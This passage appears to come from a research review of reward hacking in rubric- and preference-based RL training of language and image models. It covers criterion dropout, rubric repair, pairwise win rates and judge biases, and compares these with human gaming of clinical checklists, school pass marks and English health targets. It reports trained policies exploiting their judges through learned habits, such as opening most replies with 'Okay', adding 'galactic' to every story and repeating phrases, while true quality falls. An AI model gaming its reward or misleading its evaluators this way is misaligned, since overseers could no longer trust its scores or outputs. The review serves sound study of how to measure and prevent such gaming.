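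The proposed mechanism is that randomly dropping criteria makes the reward for broad improvement steadier than the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion is dropped half the time, both answers keep an average advantage of 2 points. But the first answer's advantage is always either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates it.

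### Near-duplicate criteria

Randomly dropping criteria works poorly if several of them reward the same thing. For example, one medical rubric for a question about the age at which children get a common elbow injury has several criteria about the same age range. If training drops one of these, the others still reward the same sentence.

If $r$ criteria are copies of each other and the program drops each independently with probability $f$, it removes their shared reward with probability only $f^r$. For three copies and a dropout rate of one half, that probability is 12.5 percent. Dropping the copies together as one block raises it to 50 percent. The researchers formed these blocks automatically by grouping criteria with similar wording.

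Dropping half the criteria independently removed only about 20 percent of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. Dropping them in blocks removed an estimated 30 percent. In training, block dropout produced reference scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. The 2.8-point gain, in medicine with the 4-billion-parameter model, comes from the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

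Duplicate criteria also make rubric size hard to interpret, because they lengthen a rubric without checking anything new. A rubric with 30 criteria may contain far fewer separate requirements, and a weighted sum then rewards the same sentence in a response several times.

The researchers tested POW3R, which gives more weight to informative criteria, meaning those on which the answers in a group differ. It did worse than the unchanged rubric, with a late reference score of 27.0 compared with 28.2 for the ordinary weighted sum. The researchers suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is currently learning to game. This was one run of a simplified version, but the result is consistent with the failure of reweighting in the clinical experiments.

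### Repairing a rubric before training

Instead of varying a flawed rubric, a developer can look for its gaps in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this search:

1. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is real and serious.
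3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the answer loses points.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and preserves the other valid criteria.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, and stops early if the rubric no longer changes.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also catches the geographical error.

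Writing an actual bad answer helped much more than only describing possible weaknesses. On nine sets of answer pairs, the original rubrics identified the better answer 70.1 percent of the time. Having a model describe possible weaknesses raised this to 71.7 percent, while the full procedure raised it to 77.1 percent. The rubrics hardly grew (from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came almost entirely from better criteria.

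Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with GRPO on rubrics from several methods. Their own rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, while the best alternative raised it to 22.8 percent. Their rubrics also led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that the policies weren't just writing longer or more elaborately formatted answers.

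Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. They didn't track a proxy and a reference score during training, so they could have missed a later decline. The attacking model also searches for defects before the policy has changed, and it may miss exploits that thousands of training steps would uncover.

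## Training experiments that replace scores with comparisons

Pairwise preferences can serve as labels for training a reward model or as the reward itself, for example as a win rate. With a reward model, the policy optimizes a continuous score, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The policy's answers are compared with other answers only when the preferences are the reward.

### Scores learned from preferences

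In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) show how a current model exploits such a score. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on counseling replies and, separately, on short stories. The counseling reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the story reward model from human preferences between stories. Both reward scores kept rising, but the counseling policy peaked at 3.69 on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, and ended at 3.37. The writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative writing benchmark.

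Some of the learned habits were very simple. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One "Okay" does no harm, so a person choosing between two replies has little reason to penalize it. The repetition is visible only across many prompts, so people can't detect it by scoring one reply or comparing two.

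Another weakness of these labels, which Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything*, is that they record which answer people chose but not why. A reward model can therefore learn to favor length, as the one for the *Echo-N1* companion chatbot did. Better data may not solve this. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so, and in each new pair the rejected reply showed one of the exploited habits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.6 percent against 78.5), and the policy exploited it too, mostly through different habits.

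Their own remedy, Dynalize, adds yes/no penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for a habit that the reward model seems to favor, and may write a penalty for it. The reward becomes

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the learned score, $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds habit $j$ in the answer and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Over the last quarter of training, the counseling policy averaged 3.84 on MindEval with the penalties and 3.39 without them. The penalties come late by design, though. "Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a penalty named it explicitly.

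Baldo and colleagues don't divide rewards by the standard deviation, so the inflation of near-ties can't explain the hacking they saw.

### Turning scores into win rates

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues set out to fix that inflation. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt. UnifiedReward, a reward model that scores each image alone, gave similar images nearly equal scores. During training, the scores rose while the images grew unnaturally dark. With another reward model, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160.

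*Pref-GRPO* replaces the score of image $i$ with its win rate in a group of $G$ images:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}(i\text{ preferred to }j)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the judge prefers image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The next table applies this to four invented answers. The last two columns treat scores less than 0.05 apart as a tie and give each answer half a win.

| Answer | Score | Normalized score | Win rate | Normalized win rate | Win rate with ties | Normalized, with ties |
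|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.67 | 0 | −1.34 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| B | 0.71 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.72 | −0.48 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.73 |

Without ties, using win rates instead of scores widens the gap between A's and C's advantages from 0.19 to 1.79, even though the two answers nearly tied. If D had scored 0.73, the four scores would be evenly spaced, and normalized scores and normalized win rates would be identical. In that case, allowing ties would give all four answers a win rate of 0.5 and the policy would learn nothing from them, which is right if they are equally good.

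Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they vary more within a group than scores do. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a larger spread makes no difference by itself. Their formula doesn't allow ties, so when the comparisons produce a clear ranking of eight images, the advantages always run from −1.53 to 1.53, however close the images are in quality.

Win rates do limit the reward for an extreme score. In a group of eight, one outlying image can get an advantage of up to 2.65 from its score, but only 1.53 from coming first in a clear ranking. An image that already beats all the others in its group gains nothing by becoming more extreme. That could slow a drift toward darker images, although the darkest image still wins if the judge prefers dark images.

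The most useful experiment in *Pref-GRPO* keeps the same reward model and only converts its scores into win rates. UniGenBench tests whether images match their prompts, and ImageReward, which was not used in training, measures image quality.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | UnifiedReward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 3.04 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
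| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 3.20 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 3.26 | 1.44 |

The conversion substantially reduced the dark drift, at least in the sample images that Wang and colleagues show. Slower learning doesn't seem to be the reason, because the policy trained on win rates also reached a higher UnifiedReward score than the policy trained on that score directly. On UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that separate the full method from raw scores. The other 5.1 points came with the switch to a reward model that evaluates two images together.

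### Generated traffic scenes

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward for videos of unusual traffic, such as a car spinning on the spot. Its video model normally receives a rough rendering of the scene for every frame, and vehicles look worse when it receives one only for every second or fourth frame. Crops of the same vehicle could therefore be ranked by quality to build the preference data without human labels.

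Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models on pairs of image crops, both using the same frozen image encoder. One scores each crop alone, and the other compares two crops and estimates which is better. The comparison model picked the better crop in 95 percent of test pairs, and the single-crop model did so in 91 percent. They then trained a video model with each reward for 200 steps on five scenarios. In the published frames, training with single-crop scores brought limited improvement and sometimes introduced artifacts, while training with comparisons produced more realistic vehicles.

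The two rewards differed in more than format. The pairwise model was more accurate, and a crop won a comparison only if the model gave it at least an 85 percent probability of being preferred. Otherwise neither crop won, much like allowing ties. The single-crop model was also handicapped because its scores lie between 0 and 1, which under its version of the Bradley–Terry formula capped the probability of any preference at 73 percent. The evidence comparing the two rewards is a set of pictures, with no independent measurement.

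### Short stories and a growing rubric

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories and measured how often the stories repeated phrases, which is one symptom of gaming. The untrained model had a repetition score of 11.51. Training on absolute scores, given with the whole rubric in view, raised it to 13.58, and one of the resulting stories had a string of stray symbols mid-sentence. The proposed method lowered the score to 7.52.

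That method makes three changes: a frozen copy of the starting model compares two stories instead of scoring one, it considers one criterion at a time, and a new criterion joins the rubric every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps because, when they trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined, while performance on the criterion kept improving.

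The paper reports repetition scores only for the untrained model, the baseline and the full method, so it is unclear which change reduced the repetition. Its tests of story quality do separate the effect of comparisons from that of the growing rubric. The first two columns of numbers show how often a judge preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's, and the last column is a score out of 100.

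| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, whole rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, whole rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Scores, growing rubric | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Comparisons, growing rubric | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Comparisons account for most of the improvement in win rates, and the growing rubric adds at most 4 points when combined with them. But the first two tests also use pairwise comparisons, so they may favor a policy trained that way. When judges gave absolute scores instead, the differences were smaller. Claude 4.5 Opus scored the full method at 40.0, the baseline at 41.1 and the untrained model at 40.8, even though it preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's in 59.2 percent of pairwise comparisons. Three professional annotators preferred the full method's stories to the untrained model's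 70.5 percent of the time overall, but they didn't compare them with the baseline's.

Motwani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so comparisons can't have helped by avoiding inflated near-ties. Without that division, the raw scores in the four-answer example would hardly distinguish A from C, while win rates would put them 0.67 apart. Saturation is a more likely explanation. The absolute scores rose until nearly every story was close to the maximum, where a judge forced to choose between two stories still provides a signal.

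On HealthBench, comparisons added much less. With a growing rubric, training improved on the starting model by 13.4 percent with scores and 14.6 percent with comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that criteria such as listing a treatment's side effects are easy enough to check that absolute scores work well. If so, the benefit of comparisons depends on how subjective the criteria are.

### Criteria written for each pair

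Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, also compare answers one criterion at a time, but the judge writes new criteria for every pair. It first lists how the two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following general guidelines. On each criterion it gives a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), with 0 for a tie. The reward is the weighted average:

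$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In the bicarbonate example, the judge might compare the short reply with one that also explains the partial dose. The criteria might be the right dose (weight 5), the explanation (4) and brevity (1). Both replies give the right dose, so the verdict on that criterion is 0. If the longer reply gets 2 for the explanation and −1 for brevity, its score is (0 + 8 − 1)/10, or 0.7.

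Jia and colleagues trained the same policy with each of three rewards. Its average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with rubric scores for single answers and 71.3 with pairwise comparisons. One benchmark, JudgeMark, accounts for about half of the 1.9-point gain of pairwise comparisons over rubric scores. These results don't measure the gap between a proxy score and a reference score.

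Comparing answers may help mainly because it lets the judge choose criteria that fit the pair. On RewardBench v2, a set of answers with known preferences, the full system was 90.7 percent accurate, and the version that scores single answers was 86.1 percent accurate. When the judge wrote the criteria before seeing the two answers, accuracy was 86.2 percent.

Jia and colleagues keep the margin of victory, which a win rate discards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason to discard it. While training the language model Beam, the developers compared the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and tried using the strength of the judge's preference as the reward. This reward saturated, reaching almost its maximum even when the answers differed little or not at all. Scores for single answers had the opposite problem, because each group occupied only about a quarter of the available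 range. Judging only which answer was better worked best. This result favors a coarse scale, at least within pairwise comparison.

### Rankings from the same judge

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the judge, rubrics and training data the same and varied only how verdicts became rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports with web search. They tried rewards based on win rates and on knockout tournaments, in which the judge picks winners from small groups and each win earns a point. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, where the starting model scored 32.1.

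| Training reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One holistic score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores for each criterion, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores for each criterion, normalized separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rates | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best tournament at that point | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The policy trained on a holistic score lost all its gains. Training on win rates worked far better, and so did training on scores for each criterion, provided the algorithm normalized each criterion separately before adding them. Absolute scores can therefore match win rates when no single criterion dominates the total.

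The tournaments' lead is less certain. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament designs, with one training run each, and the design that ranked last after 600 steps ranked first after 1,100. The judge used in training also graded the benchmark, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would score well on the benchmark too.

### The price of comparing every pair

A group of $G$ answers has $G(G-1)/2$ pairs to compare, which is 28 for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. If the judge considers 13 criteria separately, as at the end of the story experiment, eight answers need 364 comparisons. In *Pref-GRPO*, using comparisons increased the time needed to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen. For the much longer research reports, training took 89 hours with win rates and an average of 11 hours with rewards based on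 single answers.

Other designs take less compute, but each loses some information. Jia and colleagues pick one answer from the group at random and compare the others with it, which takes only seven comparisons for eight answers. If that answer is the worst, every other answer beats it, and only the margins distinguish them. Yang and colleagues use a tournament with three rounds of repeats, which needs 21 comparisons. Yu and colleagues have one model read the whole group and return a score and a rank for each answer in a single call.

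Running every comparison in both orders cancels the advantage of coming first but doubles the number of comparisons. Beam avoids the extra comparisons by putting all of the policy's answers to a given prompt on the same side. Any advantage from position then applies to every answer in the group, and GRPO removes it when subtracting the group's average reward.

### Cycles and shared biases

A judge's pairwise preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Single scores for each answer can't represent this. If all three beat a fourth answer, D, their win rates are 2/3 each and D's is 0. A policy trained on these win rates learns to avoid D and treat the other three as equal, which is sensible. In a knockout tournament, the winner instead depends on the draw. If the first round pairs A with D and B with C, A beats B in the final. If it pairs A with B and C with D, C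 beats A in the final.

Criteria written for each pair could make cycles more common, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, since the judge might compare A and B on accuracy but B and C on tone. The pairwise model in *ReinDriveGen* gives consistent verdicts when two crops swap places, but that doesn't rule out cycles among three crops.

Random mistakes in the comparisons are fairly harmless. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10 percent of all verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Such flips change an expected win rate of $w$ to $0.1+0.8w$, which moves every answer's expected win rate toward one half but keeps the answers in the same order.

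A bias that affects every comparison is much worse. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, the longest answer has a win rate of 1. Motwani and colleagues derive what this does to training. For a small update of size $\beta$, the expected change in true quality is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu\,\nu$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's answers. The other factor, $\nu$, is how far above one half the judge's chance of preferring the better answer lies, with larger quality differences counting for more. If $\mu$ is 0.2 and the judge prefers the better answer 60 percent of the time, the product is 0.02 and quality rises. If the policy finds a style that lowers the judge's accuracy to 45 percent, the product is −0.01 and further training makes the answers worse.

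A developer can't tell from the average training reward whether answers are improving or deteriorating, because win rates within a group always average one half when there are no ties. Zhang and colleagues got around this by regularly comparing the current model with the starting one. However, they used the same preference model that supplied the reward, so any bias it had would also affect this check.

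In tests without training, style distracted pairwise judges more than judges rating one answer at a time, so the risk of rewarding style may be greater for comparisons than for scores. Beam's developers had to subtract a length penalty from the reward because their pairwise judge preferred longer answers.

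## Checklists, ratings and pass marks for people

Medical schools, school systems and governments used checklists, ratings and pass marks long before anyone trained a language model on them, and the people they graded had jobs and qualifications at stake. Medical schools have compared checklists directly with ratings. Most of the evidence on cutoffs comes from schools and hospitals.

### Clinical examinations

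In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through timed stations, each with a task such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. At each station an examiner either ticks off items on a checklist or gives a *global rating*, which judges the whole performance on one or more broad scales. Switching from a checklist to a global rating changes the scoring unit and usually the scale resolution, and it lets the examiner decide how much each part of the performance counts.

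In 1996, 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training performed operations on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons marked each station. One filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating. The global ratings were more consistent from station to station than the checklist scores, and they distinguished better between junior and senior residents. Filling in the checklist first didn't improve the rating. But in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, showing the judge a rubric helped a lot. A rubric may tell a small language model what to look for, which an experienced surgeon probably already knows.

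In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) tested 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family doctors, each of whom interviewed two actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores, yet the three groups were about equally accurate in their diagnoses.

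The likely reason is that a checklist for an interview mostly gives points for asking questions. A student who doesn't know which questions matter asks all of them, while an experienced doctor may need only a few. The study was small, though, and used only two cases. The global ratings may also have overstated the doctors' skill, since examiners can often tell that a candidate is experienced and may score manner as well as skill.

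Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. When internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years took a progress test, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of 27 stations. There was only one station where ratings rose and checklist scores did not. In simulated pediatric emergencies, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found that scores in both formats rose slightly with training, and that agreement between raters was above 0.9 for both. A systematic review of 45 studies also concluded that the case for checklists was stronger than earlier work had suggested.

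The number of levels per item may explain some of the disagreement. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound with a checklist whose items had five levels instead of two. Both the checklist and a global rating distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The researchers credit the five-point items, which is plausible, but they didn't test a yes/no version of the same checklist. A heart scan is also a more standard procedure than a psychiatric interview, so an expert has less reason to skip steps.

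The old pattern still appears in some studies. In *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, surgeons practiced a step of breast reconstruction on a model. Novices averaged 9.4 on the checklist and experts 10.0, a gap of about half a standard deviation. On the global rating, they averaged 18.9 and 23.5, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. The sample was small and neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

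*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023) concludes that no format is best for every OSCE. The two kinds of score correlated, but checklists may penalize trainees for becoming more direct and efficient as they gain experience. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* points out that doctors often disagree about what belongs on a checklist and how much each item should count, especially for physical examinations.

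Almost all of these studies test whether a format recognizes skill, not whether candidates can game it. Candidates change their behavior according to how they think the examiner is scoring them, but there is little direct evidence that they recite checklist items. At least where Hodges and colleagues' result holds, a doctor who wanted a better checklist score should ask more questions than the diagnosis requires, much as trained models learn to cover more checklist items while their answers get worse.

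### Effort near a pass mark

A pass mark changes which improvements count. Suppose a school gets credit for each pupil who scores at least 60. Each pupil's score varies around an expected value with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a teacher has time to raise one pupil's expected score by 5 points. The table shows how much credit the school can expect to gain, where 100 is full credit for one pupil. The last column uses cutoffs at 40, 60 and 80, each worth a third of the credit.

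| Pupil's expected score | Gain with one pass mark | Gain with three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 58 | 19.7 | 8.4 |
| 80 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

With a single pass mark, helping the pupil at 58 counts about twelve times as much as helping either of the others, although all three would learn the same amount. The pupil at 35 will almost certainly fail anyway, and the one at 80 will almost certainly pass. Adding two more cutoffs removes most of the difference.

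*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found this pattern in Chicago's public schools. In 2002, the federal No Child Left Behind Act began judging schools by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996. The study compared pupils who took a test after it began to count with pupils who took the same test before it counted. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the distribution, but not for the least academically advantaged.

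The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that teachers shifted their attention toward whichever pupils were near the current one. That shift is hard to explain by differences in ability alone, such as pupils in the middle being easier to teach.

The pupils in the middle did score higher, so this isn't quite reward hacking. The harm is that other pupils got less help. Something similar happens under GRPO without anyone choosing it, because a pass/fail reward concentrates training on questions the policy only sometimes passes.

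C-SAIL, a US research center on education standards, recommends replacing the single cutoff with an index that has as many categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. The arithmetic supports using more categories, because a finer scale spreads the incentive more evenly, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of what pupils know.

### Time targets in English health care

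English hospitals and ambulance services faced much harsher pass marks in the early 2000s. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the government combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single public "star rating" for each organization. Managers whose organizations did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only about 40 percent in 1999–2000. After the target became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

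Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they are a rough control group for England. In March 2003, virtually no patients in England had officially been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

Some of the reported improvement was not real. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially met the target of seeing 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time. Two years later, the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. The gap hardly closed, so the official figures were probably too high throughout. But the 8-point rise in the survey figure suggests that part of the improvement was real.

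Bevan and Hood collected many examples of gaming, and they correspond fairly well to the ways a trained model can exploit an evaluation:

- **False records.** Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In an honest record, the number of responses falls off gradually as the time gets longer. In a corrected one there is a spike at eight minutes and a hole just after it.
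- **Meeting the target as worded.** Hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, so some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. Those ambulances couldn't answer other calls in the meantime.
- **Neglect of what nobody measured.** One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

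Only the first of these depends much on having a cutoff. If the government had scored ambulance services on their average response time, nobody would have had a special reason to record an 8:20 response as 7:59, though they could still have shaved time off every record. Arriving after 10 minutes instead of 15 would also have improved the score. But a finer scale for waiting times would not have helped the eye patients, because their follow-up appointments weren't scored.

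Using many indicators didn't solve that problem either. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care, and they note that a three-star hospital could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. The indicators left out most of what makes treatment good, which is hard to measure.

Nobody knows how common the gaming was, because no one systematically audited the data. In the studies Bevan and Hood quote, 7 to 33 percent of organizations were doing it. The lower figure comes from spot checks of waiting lists at 41 trusts. Auditors found reporting errors at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

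Bevan and Hood would keep targets but add independent audits of the data, more inspections in person, and some uncertainty about exactly what will be measured and when. For example, drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. Randomly dropping criteria during training relies on a similar idea, although a policy that isn't given the rubric can't plan around it as a hospital manager can.

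### Criteria compliance

Teachers disagree about whether students should see a rubric's criteria. Visibility is a separate question from granularity, but students who see a long list of precise criteria can more easily work toward the list instead of learning the subject.

For *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (2005), Torrance, Colley and colleagues interviewed 237 learners and 95 people involved in assessing them, in British colleges, workplaces and adult education. They found that teachers and assessors in all these settings coached learners through the criteria. Students handed in drafts, learned which criteria they had missed, and revised. One tutor described going through the grid for pass, merit and distinction with each student and saying things like "You've missed out M2".

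Workplace assessors coached too. One asked an apprentice mechanic why a brake pipe rusts on the inside. After a couple of wrong or vague answers, the assessor explained that brake fluid absorbs moisture and told the apprentice not to forget it next time. This is good teaching but a weak test of what the apprentice already knew.

Torrance and colleagues credit explicit criteria with helping more people stay in education and gain qualifications, but they worry that "criteria compliance" can replace learning when a tutor breaks an assignment into small steps and says how to earn each mark. Torrance repeated the argument in a 2007 article, which is now a standard reference for critics of rubrics.

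The interviews are good evidence that coaching was widespread, but not that it reduced learning. Torrance and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without explicit criteria, and they didn't give the learners an independent test afterwards. Panadero and Jonsson (2020) found similar weaknesses in the 27 critical publications they reviewed in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*. With a few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong, and several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience.

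The experimental evidence favors rubrics. *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 studies that compared students who used a rubric with a control group. After a correction for publication bias, rubrics raised academic performance by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 67th percentile. These rubrics describe several levels of quality for each criterion, so they aren't binary checklists. The researchers examined eleven factors that might change the effect, including the number of criteria and the number of levels, and most made no significant difference.

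This doesn't fully answer Torrance, because performance is also measured by a score. If a teacher grades essays with the same rubric the students had, better grades could mean that the students wrote better or just that they followed the rubric more closely. An essay on a new topic, graded by someone who never saw the rubric, would be a more convincing test.

How teachers use a rubric seems to matter a good deal. In *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) found that the most successful studies had a process in common: teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, got feedback or assessed themselves, and then revised. This is very close to the drafting and redrafting that worried Torrance and colleagues. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the improved work is evidence of learning than about what happens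 in classrooms.

### How people differ from trained models

People usually know what a test is for, and many care about that purpose. Bevan and Hood describe some health workers as "saints", who report their own failures without being asked. In 2000, a London hospital twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant program and stopped the operations itself. A student may likewise want to understand brakes as well as pass the assessment. A policy may keep good habits from earlier training, but reinforcement learning adds no such motive, because the reward comes only from the score.

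On the other hand, people can game a target on purpose from the first day. A manager who reads the eight-minute rule knows immediately that a recorded time of 8:20 misses the target. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained had no access to their rubrics and had to find what raised their scores by trial and error. People can also falsify the record, as some ambulance services did, whereas a policy normally can't write its own score and has to mislead the judge.

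People also get far fewer attempts than a policy does in training. A tutor in the college study might read the same piece of work three times, while a training run can score tens of thousands of answers, with the algorithm adjusting the policy throughout. A person is therefore more likely to find loopholes that are obvious from the rules, while a policy can also find ones that nobody would think to try, such as beginning most counseling replies with "Okay".

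For these reasons, the share of English hospitals that cheated is almost no help in predicting how often a model would. The way a pass mark directs effort applies better to models. It depends on which improvements earn credit, and teachers and training algorithms both put more effort into the improvements that do.
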